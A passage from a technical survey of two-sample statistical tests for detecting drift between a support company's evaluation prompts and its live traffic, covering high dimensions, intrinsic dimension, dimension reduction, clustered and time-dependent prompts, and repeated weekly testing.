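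Zhu and Shao checked the theory in simulations with 500 coordinates and sample sizes of 70 and 30. In one simulation, the first sample's coordinates were normal, while a growing share of the second sample's coordinates were either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The means and variances matched, and neither the energy distance nor MMD gained power as the share grew. In another, every coordinate was a fair coin flip, but many coordinates in the second sample were grouped in threes, with the third determined by whether the first two were equal. Any two coordinates were still independent, and every test Zhu and Shao tried had almost no power.

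Banerjee and Ghosh (2022), in *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence*, found the same weakness in a test that compares the shares of both samples inside balls centred on the sample points. In one sample, half of the coordinates had a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 2. In the second sample, the two halves were swapped, so the total variance was the same. The test did badly in every dimension they tried up to 1,024. Yet with 1,024 coordinates, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 128, about a thousand times that of the mean shift of length 0.5, and comparing the variances one coordinate at a time would easily reveal the difference.

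Zhu and Shao's remedy is to use the L¹ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The energy distance computed from it equals the sum of the energy distances of the separate coordinates, so it responds to any difference between marginals, including the one between normal values and values of ±1. The resulting test did best on two of three real datasets, one of electricity readings and one of earthquake records, and all tests did well on the third. However, this energy distance is exactly 0 whenever the marginals agree, even in two dimensions.

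Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, independently reach the same conclusion about the Euclidean energy distance. They propose distances that divide the coordinates into small groups, so that a test can also detect changes in dependence within a group. The user has to choose the groups, which is natural for measurements that belong together but not for the coordinates of an embedding.

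It is uncertain how far the theory applies to prompts. When the sample sizes grow, it requires the dimension to be much larger than n₁ × n₂, which is a million for two samples of 1,000. For MMD, it assumes the bandwidth is a multiple of √d fixed in advance rather than computed from the data. It also assumes the coordinates are only weakly dependent, which is doubtful for text embeddings.

### Intrinsic dimension

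Strong dependence between coordinates can make the problem much easier. Locating a point on a rolled-up sheet of paper in a room takes three coordinates, but the point can move along the sheet in only two independent directions, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, if prompts vary in only 20 independent directions, their embeddings lie on or near a 20-dimensional surface inside a space of 768 or 3,072 dimensions.

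Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if F and G lie on the same surface, the minimax rate holds with the surface's intrinsic dimension in place of d. Their chi-squared test attains this rate without knowing where the surface is. The best bin width depends on the intrinsic dimension, but a version of the test that tries several widths loses little power. They do not study the case where F and G lie on different surfaces, which they suspect needs more specialised tests. The support company's prompts would stay on one surface if customers sent the same kinds of prompt in new proportions, but prompts in a new language might well lie off it.

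A similar result holds for kernel tests. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) responds to the work on decaying power, which did not consider data with low intrinsic dimension. It proves that the sample size a kernel test needs depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of coordinates. In one experiment, the test kept its power as the images gained more pixels but still varied in the same few ways.

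Their result requires the bandwidth to shrink slowly as the samples grow, so that the kernel compares only points close together on the surface. On images of handwritten digits, a bandwidth much smaller than the median distance did better than the median heuristic. Any noise that pushes points off the surface must also be small, with a standard deviation on each coordinate below roughly the bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For 768 coordinates, that is 1/28 of the bandwidth. The guarantee is also weaker than the minimax rate. With s = 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 10, halving the L² distance multiplies the guaranteed sample size by about 16,000, compared with 128 for the best possible test.

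Some two-sample tests predict which sample a point came from by looking at its neighbours. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) shows that their performance also depends on the intrinsic dimension. If that dimension is unknown, the analyst can run the test once for every possible value and apply a Bonferroni correction without changing the rate.

The intrinsic dimension of text embeddings is far below their number of coordinates, according to recent measurements. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia with several models. They used the TwoNN estimator, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. This ratio is often well above 1 in one or two dimensions and gets close to 1 in many dimensions,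 so the dimension can be estimated from the typical ratio. For the models that accept an instruction describing the task, the estimates varied with the instruction.

| Embedding model | Coordinates | Estimated intrinsic dimension, by instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 11 to 38 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 13 to 51 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 16 to 81 |
| mE5-large-inst | 1,024 | 17 to 37 |

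For all four models, instructions for clustering gave the lowest estimates, and instructions for search or for judging similarity gave the highest.

Other measurements are in the same range. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of about 10 to 30 for older word embeddings with 300 coordinates. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports estimates from 4 to 32 for variations of a single medical text, embedded with 768 coordinates. The estimates depended on which language model wrote the variations and how much randomness it used. A company's prompts cover many subjects, so their intrinsic dimension may be higher than that of variations on one text.

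All these figures are approximate. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that estimates depend on the embedding model and that different estimators measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

Even an intrinsic dimension of 20 is high for a test that has to detect every kind of drift. With s = 1, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 4,000 times as many prompts in 20 dimensions and about two million times as many in 38, the highest estimate for gte-Qwen2. No evaluation set could grow by either factor, though both are far smaller than the 117-digit factor for 768 dimensions.

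The outlook is better for mean shifts. If the surface were flat and the prompts varied equally in 38 directions, d would be 38 in the power formula, and detecting a shift of length 0.5 would take about 205 prompts per sample instead of 810. A curved surface can extend into many more directions than its intrinsic dimension, as the rolled-up sheet does, so the number needed for an embedding is probably between 205 and 810.

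The Fasano-Franceschini test benefits much less from low intrinsic dimension than distance-based tests do, because its orthants follow the original coordinates. To benefit more, the company would first have to compute new coordinates that follow the few directions in which the data vary.

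## Reducing prompts to fewer numbers before testing

A reduction is a rule that turns each prompt into a shorter list of numbers, such as its length and the hour it arrived. The probability of a reduced value is the total probability of the prompts mapped to it. If F = G, that total is the same under both distributions, so a fixed reduction never creates a difference, and a test on the reduced prompts keeps its false-alarm rate. But a reduction hides any drift that only moves probability among prompts with the same reduced value. Rabanser and colleagues note that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect the cases are very rare when nobody is trying to evade the test.

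A fixed reduction applies the same function to both samples, and that function does not depend on the prompts under test. If the company labels the evaluation set with one version of a topic classifier and the deployment inputs with the next version, the distributions of labels can differ even though F = G.

Reduction can raise power by removing coordinates that contribute only noise. The earlier formula for mean shifts gives about 810 prompts per sample to detect a shift of length 0.5 in 768 dimensions. If a reduction to 32 numbers kept the whole shift, about 190 would be enough. But 32 directions chosen at random keep on average only 32/768 of the shift's squared length, which would raise the requirement to about 4,600 prompts per sample.

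### Chosen features

Staff can reduce each prompt and its metadata to one number or category for each feature they understand, such as length, language, topic and time of day. A test on these features can't detect changes that don't affect them. For example, it would miss billing questions becoming harder if their length and other features stayed the same.

The KS and Fasano-Franceschini tests need values with a natural order, which language and topic lack. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in each category, suits them better. Time of day has an order but no natural start. Counting hours from midnight puts 23:59 and 00:01 at opposite ends of the scale, so it is better to count from an hour with few prompts, such as 4 a.m.

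*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that replaces each user query with 21 features, because privacy rules prevent staff from reading the queries. Ordinary code measures four features, including length and language, and a language model assigns the other 17, including intent, subject area and tone. The model's mistakes lose further detail. In one check, it tended to label rarer emotions, such as curiosity, as "neutral".

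The system compares an evaluation set with real traffic one feature at a time and averages the results into a score from 0 to 1. An older set that staff assembled by hand scored 0.284. A synthetic set scored 0.897, although its makers drew each feature independently, which produces unlikely combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. A set that preserved much of the dependence between features scored only slightly higher, at 0.917. A company relying on this score could therefore miss a large change in how the features vary together.

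### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) used two common models, which return 384 and 768 numbers, and limited the input to each to 256 word pieces. Text past that limit has no effect on the embedding, so if customers began pasting error logs at the end of long messages, a test on these embeddings could miss the change.

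Differences within the window can disappear too. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) points out that different texts can have the same embedding. Even a test with a Gaussian kernel may therefore miss a difference between the text distributions.

### Principal components and random projections

Both methods replace the coordinates of an embedding with a smaller number of weighted sums. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions, so the test cannot detect changes confined to the others.

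PCA keeps the directions in which prompts vary most, but prompts may drift in other directions. Suppose the company computes its components from last spring's prompts, when nobody asked about the new product. Questions about it may differ from older questions mainly in a direction that PCA discards because prompts hardly varied along it last spring.

A random projection uses randomly chosen weights. It doesn't have to be fitted to data and isn't biased toward any kind of drift, but it keeps only a small part of most shifts, as the figure of 4,600 prompts illustrates. It also misses any change perpendicular to all the chosen directions.

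### Outputs and hidden states of the evaluated model

The company can also pass both sets of prompts through the model it is evaluating. A classifier returns a probability for each class. With a language model, the company can use the hidden states or simple properties of the answers, such as whether the model refused. Hidden states can have thousands of coordinates, so they often need further reduction.

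This reduction hides every difference in the prompts that does not affect the model's output. That is convenient if customers start typing in lower case and the assistant answers as before, but dangerous if they ask about a new product and the assistant gives its usual answer, because the outputs look normal even though the answer is wrong.

A classifier's outputs are certain to reveal drift in one case. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class stay the same. If the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of predicted against true classes) is also invertible, the distribution of its outputs changes whenever that of the inputs does. Rabanser and colleagues build on this earlier result.

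### A KS test on every coordinate

After a reduction, the simplest approach is to run a KS test on each of the K remaining coordinates. With the Bonferroni correction, each test uses a level of 0.05/K. Setting the leading term of the KS series, 2·exp(−2M²), equal to 0.05/K gives the threshold constant

M = √(ln(40K)/2)

| Coordinates | Threshold constant | Gap needed with 1,000 prompts per sample | Data needed for the same gap, relative to one coordinate |
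|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.061 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.071 | 1.4 times |
| 32 | 1.89 | 0.085 | 1.9 times |
| 768 | 2.27 | 0.102 | 2.8 times |
| 3,072 | 2.42 | 0.108 | 3.2 times |

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of K, so 768 tests need about 2.8 times as much data as one. The KS formula also gives small p-values with little computation, whereas a permutation test on each coordinate would need at least 15,359 shuffles before any p-value could reach 0.05/768.

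How well this works depends on how the shift is spread over the coordinates. If the mean of one normal coordinate moves by half a standard deviation, its two distribution functions differ by up to 0.197, and the tests will almost always detect the shift with samples of 1,000. If a shift of the same total length is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the largest difference on each is about 0.007, and the tests will almost never detect it. By the earlier formula, MMD has about 91% power in both cases. The individual coordinates of an embedding have no special meaning, so the company has little reason to expect a shift concentrated in a few of them.

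The KS test can also miss differences in shape on a single coordinate. *Two-Sample Smooth Tests for the Equality of Distributions* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhang, 2015) describes it as weak at detecting nearly anything except changes in location and scale. The paper's alternative replaces each deployment value with the share of evaluation values at or below it. Without drift, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test then averages several increasingly wavy functions of the shares and compares the results with the averages expected from an even spread, which makes it more sensitive to narrow bumps.

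The main drawback is still that tests on the marginals miss changes in the dependence between coordinates. One badly chosen coordinate can also ruin the whole procedure. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and tested 11 columns. The KS procedure raised an alarm in every case, with or without drift, because some columns worked like identification numbers and differed only because of how the researchers had drawn the two samples. A conversation number or a calendar date would cause the same false alarms in a comparison of prompts.

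### Averaging over coordinates or directions

The Bonferroni procedure depends entirely on the coordinate with the smallest p-value. The mean KS statistic instead averages the scaled gap over all d coordinates:

mean KS = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_d)/d

When the KS statistics are averaged across coordinates, many small gaps can add up to strong evidence. The average doesn't follow the usual KS distribution, so the p-value comes from shuffling whole prompts between the two samples, which preserves the dependence between coordinates. But the average still misses changes in that dependence.

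Grossi and colleagues introduced the sliced KS statistic to detect such changes. It projects the points onto many random directions and averages the scaled KS gaps along them. The distribution along a slanted direction depends on how the coordinates vary together. In the earlier example with eight prompts on two diagonals, the KS gap is 0.25 on each coordinate. Adding the two coordinates of each prompt gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the evaluation set, but 6 for every deployment input. Half of the evaluation sums and none of the deployment sums are below 6, so the KS gap along this direction is 0.5.

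Grossi and colleagues also shuffled some of each coordinate's values in the 20-dimensional mixture described earlier, which weakened the correlations between coordinates. Sliced KS detected the change when they shuffled about 2.3% of the values, and MMD at about 1.7%. Mean KS did not detect it even when they shuffled every value. A statistic that directly compares means and covariances was the most sensitive, at about 0.6%.

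But sliced KS is less sensitive than mean KS to some shifts in the marginals. When the means of the same mixture shifted, the smallest shift that sliced KS could detect was 0.036, compared with 0.005 for mean KS. A random direction mixes 20 coordinates, which probably blurs the sharp peaks that make the ordinary KS test so sensitive here. With a single correlated normal distribution, the two statistics were equally sensitive to the shift in means.

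The multivariate test by Zhou and colleagues searches for the direction in which the samples differ most instead of averaging over random directions. This search always finds some difference, even if both samples come from the same distribution (F = G), so Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using a bootstrap, a form of simulated resampling.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of reductions on two image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits described by 784 pixel values each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers each. They simulated drift by adding noise to images, by rotating, shifting or enlarging them, by making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, or by removing images of one class. They applied most changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100%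 of the images.

The researchers reduced each image to 32 numbers using PCA, random projections or an autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. They also tried an untrained autoencoder, and a classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. They then applied either KS tests with a Bonferroni correction or MMD. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each combination of reduction and test detected at the 5% level, averaged over five random splits of the data.

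| Reduction | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 38% | 59% |
| Classifier probabilities | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall. With 1,000 images, reducing the pixels with PCA worked no better than using all of them. A separate classifier, trained to distinguish the two samples, detected 21% of the shifts with 100 images and 51% with 1,000.

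Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did as well as MMD. The choice of shifts helps explain this, because noise, rotation and missing classes all change the distributions of single pixels. None of the simulated shifts was designed to change only the dependence between pixels, which separate tests would miss. The classifier's success may not carry over to a support assistant, because a language model's answer isn't a set of ten probabilities.

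The amount of drift affected detection more than the reduction method did. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 96% of the large shifts and 40% of the small ones. They detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

The tests also rejected the hypothesis of no drift between MNIST's own training and test images, which are supposed to be split at random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold for 784 pixels, and the average six leaned slightly differently in the two sets.

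Pullu and colleagues reproduced these detection rates with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05. In their own data, a fast approximation to MMD detected 80% of the strong drift with a false-alarm rate of 3%. It became unreliable when the drift changed fewer than about 0.6% of the rows.

### Results on text embeddings

Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, and the studies that have since tested text embeddings mostly compare tests rather than reductions. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* compared the distributions of texts such as clinical notes, using embeddings from a small Qwen3 model. With a sample size of 1,500, three kernel tests each had about 83% power on oncology notes, with false-alarm rates close to 5%. Most of that power seems to have come from the embedding, because the more elaborate kernels didn't increase it. Like Zakharov and colleagues' comparison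 of abstracts, this result doesn't show how well such tests detect a small change in topics.

Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, studied artificial changes to real streams of embeddings, using windows of 200 texts. Some reductions keep only the means and covariances of a sample, which can hide large differences in shape. Kaleche gives the example of a ring of points that has the same mean, covariance and overall fourth moment as a filled disc.

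A kernel test can detect such a change if its bandwidth suits the size of the feature that changed. Across 26 measurements, the median best bandwidth was 1.12 times that size. Kaleche also constructed changes to evade tests based on means, covariances, fourth moments and distances to nearest neighbours. Only the kernel test with a matched bandwidth detected them. Even if hidden shifts are rare, as suspected, someone who knows which reduction the company uses could still create one.

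### Choosing a reduction without causing false alarms

A reduction is no longer fixed if the analyst chooses it by looking at the samples under test. Suppose the analyst compares 20 independent features, picks the one that differs most and tests only that one at the 5% level. Even if F = G, the analyst will reject that hypothesis 64% of the time.

Training a classifier on the data under test is worse. With 768 coordinates and 500 prompts in each sample, a linear classifier can almost certainly label all 1,000 prompts correctly even if the labels are random, so 100% accuracy on its training data is not evidence of drift.

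PCA can cause the same problem, even though it doesn't use the labels. Suppose the company computes the components from its 1,000 evaluation prompts and then tests those same prompts against deployment inputs. In an extreme case with no drift, all 768 coordinates are independent with a variance of 1. The first component then fits chance patterns in the evaluation set, so the evaluation prompts have a variance of about 3.5 along it, while new prompts have a variance of 1. The resulting KS gap is about 0.15, well above the threshold of 0.061, so the test nearly always raises a false alarm.

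Sample splitting, which classifier two-sample tests already use, fixes all three procedures. The company randomly splits both the evaluation set and the deployment inputs in half. It uses the first halves to choose features, compute components or train a classifier, and the second halves only for the test, so the reduction doesn't depend on the data being tested. Rabanser and colleagues fitted PCA and the autoencoders on separate training images.

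The evaluation set needs to be split as well as the deployment inputs. If the evaluation set happens to contain unusually few refund questions, the staff may choose refunds as the feature to test, and every new sample of deployment inputs will seem to differ from that same evaluation set.

With 500 prompts per sample left for testing, the KS threshold for one coordinate rises from 0.061 to 0.086. This is still lower than the 0.102 that Bonferroni requires for 768 coordinates with all the data. Splitting gives the lower threshold when there are more than 40 coordinates, but the lower threshold helps only if the coordinate chosen using the first half of the data has drifted.

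The company can avoid the loss by fitting the reduction on older prompts from neither sample, or by using an embedding model someone else trained. It can also compute principal components from the pooled samples, without the labels. Shuffling the labels then leaves the components unchanged, so a permutation test remains valid.

### A plan for the support company

Suppose the evaluation set is a random sample of last spring's traffic, with its metadata, and the company wants to detect changes in who sends prompts and when, as well as in what they ask. Two tests can detect these changes.

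1. Before looking at the week's prompts, the staff write down the features, the embedding model, both tests and their significance levels. They then draw 1,000 of the 50,000 deployment inputs at random and process both samples with the same code.
2. They run the Fasano-Franceschini test on four features: length, hours since 4 a.m., years as a customer and number of earlier requests. If these are roughly independent, the fullest orthant around a typical prompt holds about 290 prompts from each sample. A fifth feature would lower this to about 215.
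3. They run MMD on the 768-coordinate embeddings, with several bandwidths combined into one p-value.
4. They use 999 shuffles for each test and reject F = G if either p-value is at most 0.025, the Bonferroni level for two tests.

The stricter level reduces power only slightly. For a mean shift of length 0.5 in the embeddings, the formula gives MMD a power of about 86% instead of 91%. Neither test needs sample splitting, because the staff chose everything in advance.

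Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for the four features and 0.21 for the embeddings. The company rejects F = G. Separate KS tests then show no clear difference in any single feature, but a plot shows that long prompts, which used to come mostly from established customers, now come mostly from new ones. The staff found this pattern by searching the samples they had already tested, so to get a valid p-value for it, they would need fresh samples of prompts from both last spring and the current week.

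## Inputs that are not independent, and tests repeated over time

The plan for the support company treats each prompt as an independent draw. In real traffic, one customer may send twenty prompts about the same broken router, and the twentieth adds little information beyond the first nineteen. A test that counts all twenty as independent evidence raises too many false alarms, and the problem gets worse as more numbers are used to describe each prompt.

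### Where dependence comes from

Prompts from one user tend to share a language, writing style and subject. Turns in one conversation are even more alike, because each refers to earlier ones. An automated sender can submit thousands of variations on one message, and an app that gets no reply may resend the same text. Traffic also follows daily and weekly cycles. If business customers write on weekday mornings and private customers at weekends, prompts from the same hour resemble each other more than prompts from different days do.

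A company can't always tell which prompts come from the same user. Seegmiller and Preum treated each anonymised IP address in WildChat as one user, since deployed models often run without lasting user accounts. But people in an office can share one address, and one person can use several. Seegmiller and Preum also kept only the first message of each conversation, which removes the dependence between turns but not between one user's conversations.

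Evaluation sets can also contain clusters, because developers fill in a few templates many times, paraphrase one seed question, or ask several questions about one passage. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Within a rule, the correlation in whether a model answers correctly averages 0.896, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

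If nobody recorded which prompts belong together, software can estimate the groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings and finds dependence among prompts in widely used benchmarks.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an average. If each cluster contains m prompts and ρ is the correlation between two prompts in the same cluster,

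design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

Suppose the company has 10,000 prompts from 500 users, 20 from each, and the lengths of two prompts from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is about 2,080. If the company compares the average length with a known long-run value, the usual test rejects when the two differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. But the true standard error is √4.8, or 2.19, times the one the test uses. The test therefore rejects when the difference exceeds 0.89 true standard errors, and its false-alarm rate is about 37% instead of 5%.

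Unequal cluster sizes make this worse. Suppose 450 of the users send 10 prompts each and the other 50 send 110 each. The average is still 20 prompts per user, but most prompts now come from users who sent 110. The design effect rises to 13.8, and the effective sample size falls to about 725.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the effective sample size is only a rough substitute for the actual sample size in other calculations. The KS test, for example, compares the shares of values below a threshold, and whether values fall below it is less correlated within users than the values themselves. If the values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2 within users, the correlation in whether they fall below the median is only 0.13, so the design effect at the median is 3.4 instead of 4.8.

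The company can also estimate the design effect without knowing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error of an average s̄:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. Dividing the clustered SE² by the ordinary SE² gives the estimated design effect. The estimate needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 and gives a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with only 11 to 20 clusters.

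### Why shuffling single prompts fails

If a customer sent twenty prompts this week, all twenty carry the label "deployment" in the real data. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts splits the twenty between the two samples, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out. The shuffled statistics therefore vary less than the real statistic would without drift, and ordinary differences between users look like drift. Formally, individual prompts are not exchangeable, because swapping prompts between users changes their joint distribution.

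The error grows with dimension. Suppose a test compares the two sample means by their squared distance, which is nearly what MMD does with a large bandwidth. If the d coordinates are uncorrelated and both samples have a design effect of c, then without drift the scaled statistic follows c times a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, but the test uses the threshold for c = 1. As d grows, the chi-squared distribution becomes narrower relative to its mean, so even a c slightly above 1 puts much of the statistic's distribution past the threshold.

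| Coordinates | False-alarm rate, design effect 1.08 | False-alarm rate, design effect 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 37% |
| 4 | 7% | 74% |
| 10 | 7% | 96% |
| 50 | 11% | over 99% |
| 768 | 43% | over 99% |

The company's plan leads to the smaller design effect. If the week's 50,000 prompts come from 2,500 users who send 20 each, a random sample of 1,000 contains on average only 0.38 other prompts from the same user as any given prompt. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.08. That hardly matters for the test on four features, but it could ruin the test on 768-coordinate embeddings. (Embedding coordinates are correlated, which acts like a lower dimension and makes the increase smaller.)

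These rejections are correct in the sense that this week's 50,000 prompts do differ from last spring's, because different customers happened to write. But the company wants to know whether its customers' questions have changed, not whether different customers wrote.

Retries are especially likely to cause false alarms in nearest-neighbour tests. A repeated prompt and its original are each other's nearest neighbours, and both usually fall in the same sample. If a tenth of the prompts in each sample belong to such pairs, the share of neighbours from the same sample rises from about 50% to 55%, which is usually enough for a false alarm with 1,000 prompts per sample.

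Dependence can also make a test too cautious. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (Nevalainen, Larocque and colleagues, 2018) shows that ignoring clusters can underestimate the variance when each cluster lies entirely in one sample, but can overestimate it when clusters are split between the samples. If the same customers wrote equally often last spring and this week, their individual habits cancel out when the samples are compared. With a correlation of 0.2 between inputs from the same customer, a nominal 5% test of the means would then have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and less power.

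### Treating the user as the unit

If no user appears in both samples, the company can shuffle whole users instead of prompts, so that all of a user's prompts have the same label. This works with any statistic, including Fasano-Franceschini and MMD. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) reports simulations in which tests that ignored clusters had false-alarm rates of 9% to 14%, while permutation tests that accounted for them had rates much closer to 5%.

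Shuffling whole users is valid only under certain conditions. Nevalainen and colleagues allow swaps only between clusters of the same size, and Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, also require the same covariance within those clusters. The company could instead treat each user's number of prompts as part of the data it samples with that user. It could then swap any two users, but the test might reject only because customers had started sending more prompts. Users must also be independent of one another, which fails if an outage makes hundreds of them write about the same fault.

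For users who appear in both samples, the company can shuffle labels within each user's prompts. This tests whether individual users have changed what they send, but it can't detect drift caused by new users. Winkler and colleagues also handle nested groups, such as turns within conversations within users. Restricting the shuffles lowers the number of possible ones, which can reduce the test's power.

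The easiest way for the company to repair its plan is to draw one prompt per user, since 2,500 users a week are enough to supply 1,000 prompts. It would have to sample the evaluation set the same way, because sampling by user changes the distribution being tested. In the example with unequal clusters, the 50 heaviest users send 55% of all prompts but would supply only 10% of a sample with one prompt per user. The test would also miss a change in the share of traffic from heavy users.

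### Dependence over time

Sampling one prompt per user doesn't remove dependence between prompts that different users send at about the same time. Climate scientists face a similar problem, since a warm day usually follows a warm day. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, studied its effect on the two-sample KS test. The study assumes a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is r times the previous one plus fresh random noise. For the average of such a series,

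effective sample size = n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

If the company's hourly average prompt length has r = 0.6, the 168 hours of a week are worth only 42 independent ones.

Lanzante compared the ordinary KS test with one whose critical values came from simulations of this process. At correlations common in daily temperatures, in about 30% to 50% of cases the ordinary test rejected and the simulation-based test did not. Substituting the effective sample size overcorrected, missing about 5% to 10% of the simulation-based rejections. The overcorrection fits the calculation for clusters, because shares below a threshold are less correlated than the values themselves. Lanzante recommends the simulated critical values only for data that the autoregressive model describes reasonably well. The model does not fit hourly traffic with strong daily and weekly cycles.

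The company can avoid most of the effect of cycles by comparing whole weeks with whole weeks, and can then shuffle the weeks as blocks. With four weeks in each sample, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Exchanging the two samples doesn't change MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three weeks in each sample, it is 0.10, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. The weeks must also be roughly independent, and they may not be if the same customers return from week to week.

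A block bootstrap uses shorter blocks. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, developed one for comparing a single series with a family of distributions, such as the normal. The procedure repeatedly builds an artificial series from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence within each block. A common rule sets the block length to the cube root of the number of observations. For the company's 50,000 weekly prompts, that is 37 prompts, or about seven minutes of traffic. Such blocks would keep the turns of a quick conversation together but would not preserve the daily cycle. Chandy and colleagues note that the length should ideally depend on how strong the dependence is. Their method also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't change over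 time.

#### The wild bootstrap for MMD

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, keep the observations in their original order. They multiply each observation's contribution to MMD by a random weight that changes gradually:

Wₜ = e^(−1/L) × Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/L)) × εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh standard normal noise and L sets how many steps the weights take to change substantially. Neighbouring observations get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them. Because the weights average zero, a lasting difference between the samples largely cancels out. Recomputing MMD many times with new weights shows how it would vary without drift, and the test rejects if the observed MMD exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

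In the experiments, both samples had the same distribution, so every rejection was a false alarm. In a Gibbs chain, an algorithm generates each draw from the previous one.

| Samples | Shuffling single observations | Wild bootstrap, range across versions or sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws and a Gibbs chain | 53% | 5% to 11% |
| Two Gibbs chains | 68% | 6% to 11% |
| Two synthetic sounds, 20 numbers per observation | over 96% | 11% to 15% |

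The wild bootstrap greatly reduces the problem, though its false-alarm rate can remain two or three times the intended 5%. It also needs enough data. When the sounds differed, it detected the difference 60% of the time with samples of 300 and 200, and over 99% of the time with samples of 900 and 600. The theory requires both series to be stationary and independent of each other, with dependence within each series that fades quickly over time. Strong weekly cycles violate stationarity, and returning users can violate the other two conditions.

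#### Learning from past weeks

The company can also measure ordinary variation by comparing the evaluation set with many past weeks and ranking this week's statistic among the results. The p-value formula is the same as for a permutation test, with past weeks in place of shuffles. This needs no model of how users or hours depend on each other, but it takes at least 19 past weeks before p can reach 0.05. It works only if this week would be exchangeable with those weeks without drift. Christmas week might not be, and if prompts were already drifting last year, the company would count that drift as ordinary variation. It should also leave out the weeks that supplied the evaluation prompts, because their statistics tend to be unusually small.

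### Testing every week

If there is no drift, the probability of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number of false alarms is 2.6.

Weekly tests against the same evaluation set are not independent. Suppose each test compares the mean of one feature between the 1,000 evaluation prompts and 1,000 new ones. Half the variance in each comparison comes from the evaluation set, so the weekly results have a correlation of 0.5. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year then falls to about 63%, but the expected number is still 2.6, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer evaluation sets. If the evaluation mean is two standard errors from the true mean, each week's test has a 22% chance of a false alarm. Alarms in three separate weeks are therefore much weaker evidence of drift than three independent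 alarms would be.

A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests would lower the significance level of each to about 0.001. The company would also have to fix the number of tests in advance, and the correction would cover only that year's tests.

### Continuous monitoring by betting

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that the company can check after every prompt and continue for as long as it likes. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two distributions differ. Each round has three steps.

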